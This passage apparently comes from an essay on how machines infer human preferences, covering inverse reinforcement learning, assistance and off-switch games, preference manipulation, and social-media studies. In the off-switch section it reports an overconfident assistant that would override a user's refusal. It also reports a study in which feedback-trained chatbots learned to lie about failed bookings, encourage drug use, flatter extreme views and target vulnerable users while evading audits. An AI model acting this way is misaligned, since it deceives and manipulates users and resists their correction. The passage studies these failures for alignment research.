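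Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by the difference in their numbers. If Omar's reward for fries is 0.01 higher than for salad in one function and 0.01 lower in the other, the numbers are very close, but the preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

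By this measure, an error in β does no harm as long as β is positive. But an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor for later rewards, or in the assumed effects of actions on the world, can lead to inferred rewards that are almost unrelated to the true ones.

A walk in the park shows how this can happen. Omar's discount factor is 0.9 per step, and he doesn't care whether he goes for the walk. A machine that thinks his discount factor is 0.89 could explain this by giving him 890 units of reward for entering the park and −1,000 for leaving one step later, since

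890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0.

If the machine then plans for him with the correct factor, the walk is worth 890 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −10, so the machine will make some effort to keep him out of the park. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes the error a thousand times worse.

Nobody would believe that Omar has such strange rewards, which largely explains why the two groups disagree. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the players' goal of landing on a pad was built into the machine, which had to infer only one number, the pad's position. A machine limited to so few possibilities can't infer huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the true rewards are not excluded. This is easy to ensure for a video game, but for a whole life it requires a list of everything that matters to someone, which nobody has.

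Even the optimistic result weakens for people who care about the distant future. Hong and colleagues' limit for errors about the discount factor contains the term 1/[(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)], where γ₁ and γ₂ are the true and assumed factors. This term is about 4 when both factors are near 0.5, but 5,000 when they are 0.99 and 0.98. Preferences over complete futures involve factors close to 1, where the term is large.

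### Learning how people err

Researchers have built many biases into their models by hand, including impatience, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about how a machine's controls work. Each addition assumes that the person has that bias in roughly the form modelled, and an undiscovered bias will still look like a preference.

The alternative is to learn the biases from data. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning a person's way of planning separately from the person's rewards. One version needs some tasks where the person's rewards are already known, so that it can identify the person's mistakes. It assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. Another version starts from a model of noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the data, which assumes that people are close to rational. They found it difficult to learn biases without such prior knowledge.

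A more recent approach, presented by Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, assumes that someone comparing two options first simplifies each feature by some rule and then combines the results by a fixed rule. They applied it to choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Some people in an earlier study had considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others had counted the features in each patient's favour. The method can learn rules like these for each individual, and it predicted choices at least as well as earlier models.

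Even if we know the rule a person follows, we don't know whether he would stand by it. Someone who treats one child and four children alike may think it matters only whether there are dependents, not how many. Or he may have ignored the number to save effort, and be embarrassed when somebody points it out. A hospital system that copied his rule would act on it in either case.

### Predicting choices without inferring goals

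Language models have made it possible to predict people's choices without first working out what they want. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model further trained on records of 160 psychological experiments, written out in ordinary language. In these experiments, which include gambles, memory tests and games with slot machines, 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices.

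The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments unlike any in the training data. The table converts the scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
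| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine game with three machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | no model available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also reproduced differences between people. In one game, some human players plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded before, and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same range.

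Several critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that matching human behaviour shows that Centaur matches human mental processes. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* tested Centaur on some tasks with the instructions removed or replaced with misleading ones, so that a person could not have done the tasks properly. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on statistical patterns in the records rather than on what the participants were trying to do.

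A builder who only wants to predict choices can ignore much of this criticism, but the tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues are harder to ignore. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Limits on memory and speed are a major source of human error, so a simulation that lacks them may be least reliable when people's choices fail to match their goals.

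### Simulating particular people

Centaur predicts how participants behave in experiments, but a machine that serves Omar has to predict his behaviour in particular. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model simulate each person from their interview. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

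For HugAgent, a later and more demanding test of such simulations, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, the best model inferred people's current beliefs with 78 per cent accuracy. When the researchers changed the circumstances and asked what each person would then think, the best accuracy was 69 per cent. People agreed with their own earlier answers 86 per cent of the time, so on this second task the best model did about 80 per cent as well as they did.

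The interviews clearly helped. With them, GPT-4o's score on the new circumstances rose from 40 to 63 per cent. But more conversation didn't always help further, and another model became slightly worse as the interviews went on. On healthcare, when a person's view changed, GPT-4o predicted the direction correctly 89 per cent of the time, but it was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a view would change. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports another study in which simulations failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on. Stronger language models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to what will be possible.

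The changed circumstances matter most for Russell's test, because a complete future differs from the present in far more ways than a world with a new healthcare policy does. Nobody can check a prediction about a choice between complete futures, since the person will never make that choice. Trusting the prediction means assuming that methods that work for survey questions also work for choices between whole lives.

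Even a perfect predictor would give the machine only what Armstrong and Mindermann's machine starts with, which is complete knowledge of what someone would do. A perfect simulation of the students in the disease experiment would switch options with the wording just as they did, but it would not show which wording brought out what they cared about. The machine could ask each simulated student which answer he would take back on reflection, but it would then be assuming that his second thoughts are a better guide to what he cares about than his first.

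## Acting on an uncertain target without changing it

Whatever method a machine uses to infer what Omar wants, it will still be unsure when it has to act. Russell considers this uncertainty an advantage because it gives the machine a reason to let people correct it. The argument works well in a simple case, but it is harder to defend when people make mistakes about what they want, and harder still when the machine can change what they want.

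### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person who may not know it is there. In an assistance game, the two act together. At each step both choose an action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the current situation, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for whatever determines the person's goal. The person knows θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ, and looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected total

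E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

updating its probabilities as the person acts.

When a person and a machine share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to look for hints. If Omar sets out four plates before cooking, the machine can treat the plates as a message about how many people are coming.

Uncertainty about θ affects what a machine does only if the machine can still learn more about θ. If it can't, it may as well average the possible rewards and act as though the average were certain. A person who can switch the machine off is one possible source of further information.

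### The hotel and the off switch

Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with a hotel booking, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells with a user called Alice. Her assistant is considering an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. It has three options:

- Book at once, which is worth 10 on average.
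- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the hotel and let Alice decide. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would benefit and approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. This option is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking Alice first is better than booking straight away by 8 on average, because she would refuse a bad booking. There is a 40 per cent chance that the booking would be bad, and a bad booking would be worth −20 to her on average.

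*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, proves the general result that if the person always decides correctly, letting her decide is never worse for the machine than its other options. It is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the plan would help or harm her. The proof depends on her decision reflecting what the plan is worth to her, so it gives the machine no reason to leave alone a switch that lightning might press.

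Now suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. She sometimes refuses a good booking and sometimes approves a bad one, so asking is worth

(1 − e) × 0.6 × 30 + e × 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 26e.

Asking is better than booking at once only while the error rate e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. The machine can tolerate that much error only because it is so unsure. Neth also considers an assistant that puts the value between −10 and +90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate above about 1.2 per cent makes asking worse.

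At an error rate of 2 per cent, this confident assistant would still expect the hotel to be worth 2.8 to Alice after hearing her refuse it. If it could override her refusal, it would book the hotel anyway. Neth concludes that a reason to listen to someone is not always a reason to obey her.

Mistakes do less damage if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person as a noisy chooser, much like the one in inverse reinforcement learning. In the original hotel case, suppose Alice approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/10)), where U is the hotel's value to her. She then refuses a hotel worth 5 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth 40 only about 2 per cent of the time. She decides wrongly in about 14 per cent of cases, and asking her is worth about 16.5. If she made mistakes at that same overall rate regardless of the stakes, asking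 would be worth 14.4.

When the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from asking = σ² × (average sensitivity of her approval to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term is larger when the machine is less certain and when her answers track her interests more closely. The second is the loss from her overruling the machine at random.

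Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge. But an overconfident machine could treat Alice like the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a machine will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain. The hotel case shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

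A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because the machine would then have no basis for choosing which hotel to propose, and the loss would grow with the number of hotels. Neth argues that the designer has to get the machine's initial probabilities right, which may be as hard as writing down the right objective. This is a serious objection, because Russell introduced uncertainty so that nobody would have to write down the right objective.

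The machine may also have information that Alice doesn't. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues find that the result for fully informed people then no longer holds, even if the person reasons perfectly. An assistant with information that Alice's usual hotel has closed might predict that she will refuse the expensive one because she thinks her usual one is still open.

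### What counts as a wrong decision

If Alice's choice is her preference, she can't choose against it, so e is zero by definition and asking is never worse than acting. This makes the constitutive reading attractive to anyone worried about control.

But Russell's definition concerns a choice between two films, and Alice is answering a question on her phone. She might refuse because she misread the price, even though she would have accepted if she had watched the films. Her refusal would then be a mistake even by the standard of her own dispositions. The error rate is zero only if her preference is defined as her answer to the machine, and a machine that used that definition would have to obey the toddler.

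On the evidential reading, e is the rate at which her decisions depart from her evaluations. This rate may be low for a holiday booking, but it could be very high for the unwilling addict. Suppose a machine proposes throwing out his supply, and the possible values of doing so span the same range as in the hotel example. If his craving makes him answer wrongly more than 31 per cent of the time, throwing it out without asking has a higher expected value than asking him first.

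So a machine that aims at evaluations can have less reason to accept correction than one that aims at choices. A designer who wants to help the addict without overruling him could add a separate rule that the machine must always accept a refusal. The machine could follow this rule and still model people as making mistakes. But the designer would need another way to enforce the rule, because Russell's argument from uncertainty would no longer give the machine a reason to follow it.

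### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of the building game Minecraft, the player can see a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

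With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions, much as the program AlphaZero searches through moves in chess or Go.

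The researchers used a simulated player to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants. The first predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, as autocomplete does. The second was the same system as the first, with further training to imitate a human expert.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
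| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Autocomplete trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, their average ratings were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

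The assistants' performance depended heavily on the simulated player they trained with. Players modelled as rational or nearly rational completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. Assistants that trained with these models performed worst. The best assistants trained with models that combined records of real players with some planning.

The experiment shows that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals, but it avoids most of the difficulties about preferences. The researchers gave each player a goal, which stayed the same until the house was finished. They could therefore check the assistant against a correct answer, without having to ask whether the player really wanted that house.

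### Satisfying a preference by changing it

Suppose Alice's assistant spends a month showing her glossy articles about luxury hotels before it asks about the booking. The articles raise the hotel's value to her by 40, whatever it was before. That value now lies between 0 and 100, with an average of 50, so she approves every time. The assistant has deferred to her completely and scores 50 instead of 18, but by the values she had at the start, the hotel is still worth 10 on average.

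On the constitutive reading, Alice now prefers the hotel, and the machine has given her what she prefers. This reading gives no grounds for objecting to how she came to prefer it. A basic assistance game avoids this problem by keeping θ fixed, so changing Alice's preferences doesn't increase the machine's reward. But the machine must then keep serving what she wanted on the first day, even if she has since changed her mind for good reasons.

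Russell recognises that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he notes that propaganda already does this. He can't simply forbid changes to preferences, because a newborn has nothing like an adult's preferences and has to acquire them. He suspects that children acquire many of theirs by working out what would explain the behaviour of the people around them. He also finds it hard to see how a person could change her preferences rationally, since the change makes her future self less likely to do what she now wants done.

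### Which self to serve

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Ruth now values taking her job abroad at 2 and staying at 5. She will come to value going at 9 if she goes, and staying at 6 if she stays. With a weight of w on her later self and 1 − w on her present self, going is worth 2 + 7w and staying is worth 5 + w, so she should go if w is more than a half.

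Averaging takes account of both Ruth's present self, who has to make the move, and her later self, who will live with it. But it needs a common scale for their utilities, which their choices alone can't establish. It also gives a machine a reason to influence her. With a weight of only a quarter on the later self, the average favors staying. But if the machine could make her later self value the job at more than 15, the same formula would favor going.

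The social theorist Jon Elster discussed a different kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which a person forms unintentionally because the alternative is out of reach. He distinguished it from deliberately shaping one's own character, as when someone who can't become a concert pianist sets out to enjoy teaching. Both processes may produce the same preference, so the person's later choices and evaluations may not show which one took place. Elster thought reversibility was one sign of an adaptive preference. A fox that had merely adapted would want the grapes again once it could reach them.

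A machine can close the gap between what people want and what they have by giving them what they want or by getting them to stop wanting it. The second is often easier. A care assistant that finds outings hard to arrange might stop mentioning them until its user no longer asks. But not every adaptation to what is available is bad. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference can be rational if the person who has it endorses it. The user who has stopped asking for outings might also endorse her quieter life, which is a reason to ask how she came to endorse it.

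### Eight objectives for changing people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a person's way of evaluating things, θ, as something that can change. The machine's actions affect both the world and θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The paper then discusses which scores the machine should maximise.

Its main example is Bob, whom a machine can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He would hate the first dose and score it at −100. Once converted, he would score each further dose at 100. If the machine uses the score Bob gives at the time of each dose, three doses are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the machine does better by converting him. Another example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original wish would push him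 into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every further step at −10.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds problems with all of them.

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the machine plans far enough ahead |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Locks in early views, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
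| The person as he would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping him change for the better, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| The person at each moment, but the machine must leave the course of his preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Makes the machine less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer selects | The designer has to know which version is right, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
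| Every version he could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. The paper likens training on people's ratings of finished answers to the second, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect. Learning a person's preferences first and then optimising for them is closer to the third.

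Limiting how far ahead the machine plans does not solve the problem. It can prevent slow efforts to change people's preferences, so a machine that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But clickbait works immediately and users lose trust in the recommendations later, so a machine that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss.

The scores also can't show which kinds of influence are acceptable. Suppose Bob is introduced to opera instead of conspiracy material. He finds his first evening unbearable, then comes to love opera, and gives the same scores as before. Many people would be glad that a friend had taken Bob to the opera but appalled if the friend had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The two cases differ in what he comes to believe and how, and the scores don't include either.

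### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the good and bad ratings. They used four settings:

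- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, talked to the chatbot as a therapist. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
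- Users asked political questions. It learned to agree strongly with whatever views they held, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the third setting clearly involves changing what someone chooses to do with their life. The researchers call that setting unrealistic because they arranged for users who took the harmful advice to have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. In the other settings, the therapist and the political adviser mostly learned to approve of what users already wanted or believed, and the booking assistant exploited users' ignorance.

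They also varied how many of the therapy users would reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility or dependence, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This makes the problem hard to catch, because an auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones.

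Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it to, and without needing to plan much. It needed only random variation in its replies and ratings that rewarded the wrong ones. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from these experiments how often this would happen with real users.

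### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, starts from the view that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a machine that deals with them for years can't avoid influencing them. It criticises the last objective in the table because inaction always satisfies it and may often be all that it recommends. Its own proposal lets the machine pursue a person's well-being within five limits:

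- Coherence: it should not set her immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- Endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: it may change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with some baseline.
- Accuracy: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

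Bob's case shows why the proposal needs several limits. Endorsement alone would not protect him, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Coherence might not either, since a committed conspiracy theorist can have no inner conflict. The limit on false beliefs protects him and still lets the machine take him to the opera.

That limit helps Alice less. The glossy articles might be accurate and still give her expensive tastes, so her protection depends on how much influence the designer allows. The paper leaves open both that amount and how to measure a change in preferences. Its formula compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the machine. A machine that was equally likely to push an undecided voter to either extreme would leave the average unchanged, so the formula would show no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

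The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Comparing Ruth with how she would have developed without the machine makes sense if the aim is to prevent manipulation. But if she has learned from years of discrimination to expect very little, the same comparison makes her low expectations the standard and counts any attempt to raise them as interference. The paper acknowledges this and suggests other baselines for some purposes, such as a human tutor for educational software.

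### Whether evaluations would be safer

A machine that aimed at people's evaluations would gain less from some kinds of influence. A new craving or habit changes what someone chooses without changing what he thinks is worth having, so a chatbot that served the judgement of a man trying to give up drugs would gain nothing by making him want them more. The booking assistant would gain nothing by lying, because its users value having a ticket rather than believing they have one.

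But evaluations can change too. In the model of Bob and Derek, θ covers everything that affects how a person judges what happens, including beliefs and emotions. After his conversion, Bob clicks on conspiracy material and also thinks it is important. A machine rewarded for satisfying his evaluations would have as much incentive to convert him as one rewarded for satisfying his choices, and it would have to change his mind more thoroughly to succeed. This could be worse for him because, unlike an unwilling addict, he would no longer object to what he does.

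So aiming at people's evaluations removes the incentive to bypass their judgement, but can strengthen the incentive to change it. Either target needs a further rule about which changes to it are acceptable.

Russell's films could help to supply that rule, because a complete future includes how the person comes to want what she wants in it. Alice could watch one film in which friends introduce her to good hotels and another in which her assistant spends a month making her more receptive to them, and pick the first. Her evaluations could also help to supply the rule, if she disapproves of being influenced in the second way. In both cases the machine would be following Alice's present views about how she may change. Those views would be locked in if it never asked her again, but if it asked her every year, its influence on her over the past year might have shaped her answers.

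## Checking choices against people's own judgements

A feed that shows people whatever they click on will look successful if judged by clicks. Its designers need other evidence to find out whether it serves what its users value. They can ask users what they wanted to see, first when they have time to think and again once they know how things turned out. They can also offer people a way to restrict their own choices, or everyone's, and see who would pay for it.

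### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos when they are in front of him, so he has always kept just a few small bags in the house. The pantry records only that he finishes every bag, so it starts ordering large ones. Although it predicts his eating very well, he would hardly mind losing it.

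They call this an inversion problem because the designer has only records of behaviour and must work backwards from them to a state of mind. A submarine commander has a similar task with sonar, which records how long sound takes to return. The commander needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. To work out what the pantry's owner wants, the designer would need a theory of how people's wants lead to their actions. More records of what the owner eats would improve the predictions without revealing whether he wanted to eat it, which is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals and mistakes.

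Systems that copy experts have the same problem. A program trained on radiologists' readings of X-rays learns to predict what a radiologist will say, but a hospital wants the radiologist's considered opinion. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift, and in 2023 Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no such program that allowed for fatigue.

Their remedy relies on some behaviour being more automatic than other behaviour. People click without thinking, but they seldom finish a long article that way. When clicks and finished articles suggest different preferences, a designer has reason to distrust the clicks. A platform can also survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of click go with satisfaction, then apply the results to all users. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because even the most deliberate behaviour the platform records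 may be partly automatic.

### Asking people what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran this kind of check on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, such as by replying or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. The users read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Since both feeds reflected the user's own decisions about whom to follow, a large difference between them would suggest that the ranking was the cause.

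Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users who were surveyed rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. So asking people what they want on reflection can reveal a gap between what they click on and what they endorse, but it can't show that what they endorse is fair to others.

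An earlier audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe, found that the main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India). Users said they valued these posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same bias. Milli and colleagues suggest, however, that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case reflection would not remove it.

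The Twitter users chose from only about 20 tweets each, half of them picked by the ranking under test. They were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and they may have tired of answering questions. They could also say they didn't want to see angry tweets without having to give anything up.

### Paying for a limit

People who pay to restrict their own behaviour show that they want the restriction. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded the time they spent on five social media apps and web browsers. A random group could set daily limits, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes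 a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

Another random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

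The researchers combined the two results in a model. Limits directly save people 22 minutes a day. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use further, bringing the long-run saving to 48 minutes a day. On this estimate, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spent on the apps. The figure depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger one.

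A platform that counted every minute of use as a benefit would therefore be wrong about nearly a third of those minutes. The error would vary widely between users. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also point out that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it.

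Demand for limits can mislead in both directions. Some people might accept a tool because they misunderstand it or want to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues think this unlikely here, since participants kept their limits for so long, but their surveys guided people through setting limits to match their stated ideal, and simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. Demand can also be too low, because people who don't foresee temptation have no reason to want protection from it. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about 4 per cent.

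Someone who sets a limit on Sunday and tries to get around it on Monday has made two conflicting choices, and it isn't clear which one reflects her preferences. The Monday choice may come from a craving, but the Sunday one may come from an unrealistic idea of how she ought to live. Her willingness to pay for the limit shows that the conflict is real and that she took it seriously on Sunday, but not that her Sunday choice was right.

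### Switching it off for everyone

People also use things they wish they didn't for reasons other than poor self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students do best by answering honestly. Each student states the lowest payment she would accept, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she takes it and deactivates her account. If she says $60 when she would accept $40, she risks missing an offer of $50.

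The researchers asked each student for a price in three situations. In the last, they proposed to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university, including her own, if two-thirds of the students there signed up. The table shows the average answers of platform users.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
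| She leaves, and the researchers have asked all the other participants to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid to leave the platform on their own, but would have paid for everyone to leave, themselves included. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay something for everyone to leave their platform.

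These answers are consistent. Take the average TikTok user and set the future in which nobody at her university uses TikTok at 0. The future in which everybody uses it, including her, is then worth −$24. Leaving alone is worse for her than that by $55, so the future in which everybody uses it except her is worth

−24 − 55 = −$79.

She uses TikTok because −24 is better than −79. When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use a product because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist.

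This case is a problem for a machine that learns from everyday choices, but it helps Russell. In daily life the student can choose only between −24 and −79, and an observer who sees her open the app every day will conclude that TikTok is good for her. Russell's films could also show her the third future, and she would pick it. The way she would choose between whole futures agrees with her evaluation, and it is hidden only because the market doesn't offer her the third one. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect, that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only one user quit.

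Her preference doesn't give her own assistant a reason to delete the app, because deleting it would make her worse off by $55 as long as the other students stay on it. Only somebody who can act for the whole university could give her the future she prefers, and that person would have to take into account the 40 per cent of TikTok users who would not pay for that future.

Doubt that the switch-off would happen doesn't seem to explain the results. Students in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45 per cent on average, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. A general dislike of phones doesn't explain the results either, since students wanted to keep navigation apps even when the offer covered everyone. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram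 survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

### Raters compare answers, not futures

Language models learn from a different kind of choice. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, usually with the same noisy-choice formula that linked Omar's lunches to his rewards, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. With newer methods, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model.

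Russell's viewer compares two lives after seeing how each turns out, whereas a rater compares two pieces of text and has to guess what would follow from each, and the text can influence that guess. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the shop's chatbot admits this, she buys nothing, which we can count as 0. If it claims that one of the televisions is 8K, she expects a purchase worth 1 but gets one worth −1. A rater who has seen only the conversation compares 1 with 0 and prefers the lie, but one who also knows that the television isn't 8K compares −1 with 0 and prefers the truth.

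Real users may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, for example by replacing their own judgement about what to value or do. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the study's 1.5 million conversations had the potential for severe disempowerment, depending on the subject. The ratings alone can't show whether those users would have judged the conversations differently a month later.

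### Rating after the consequences

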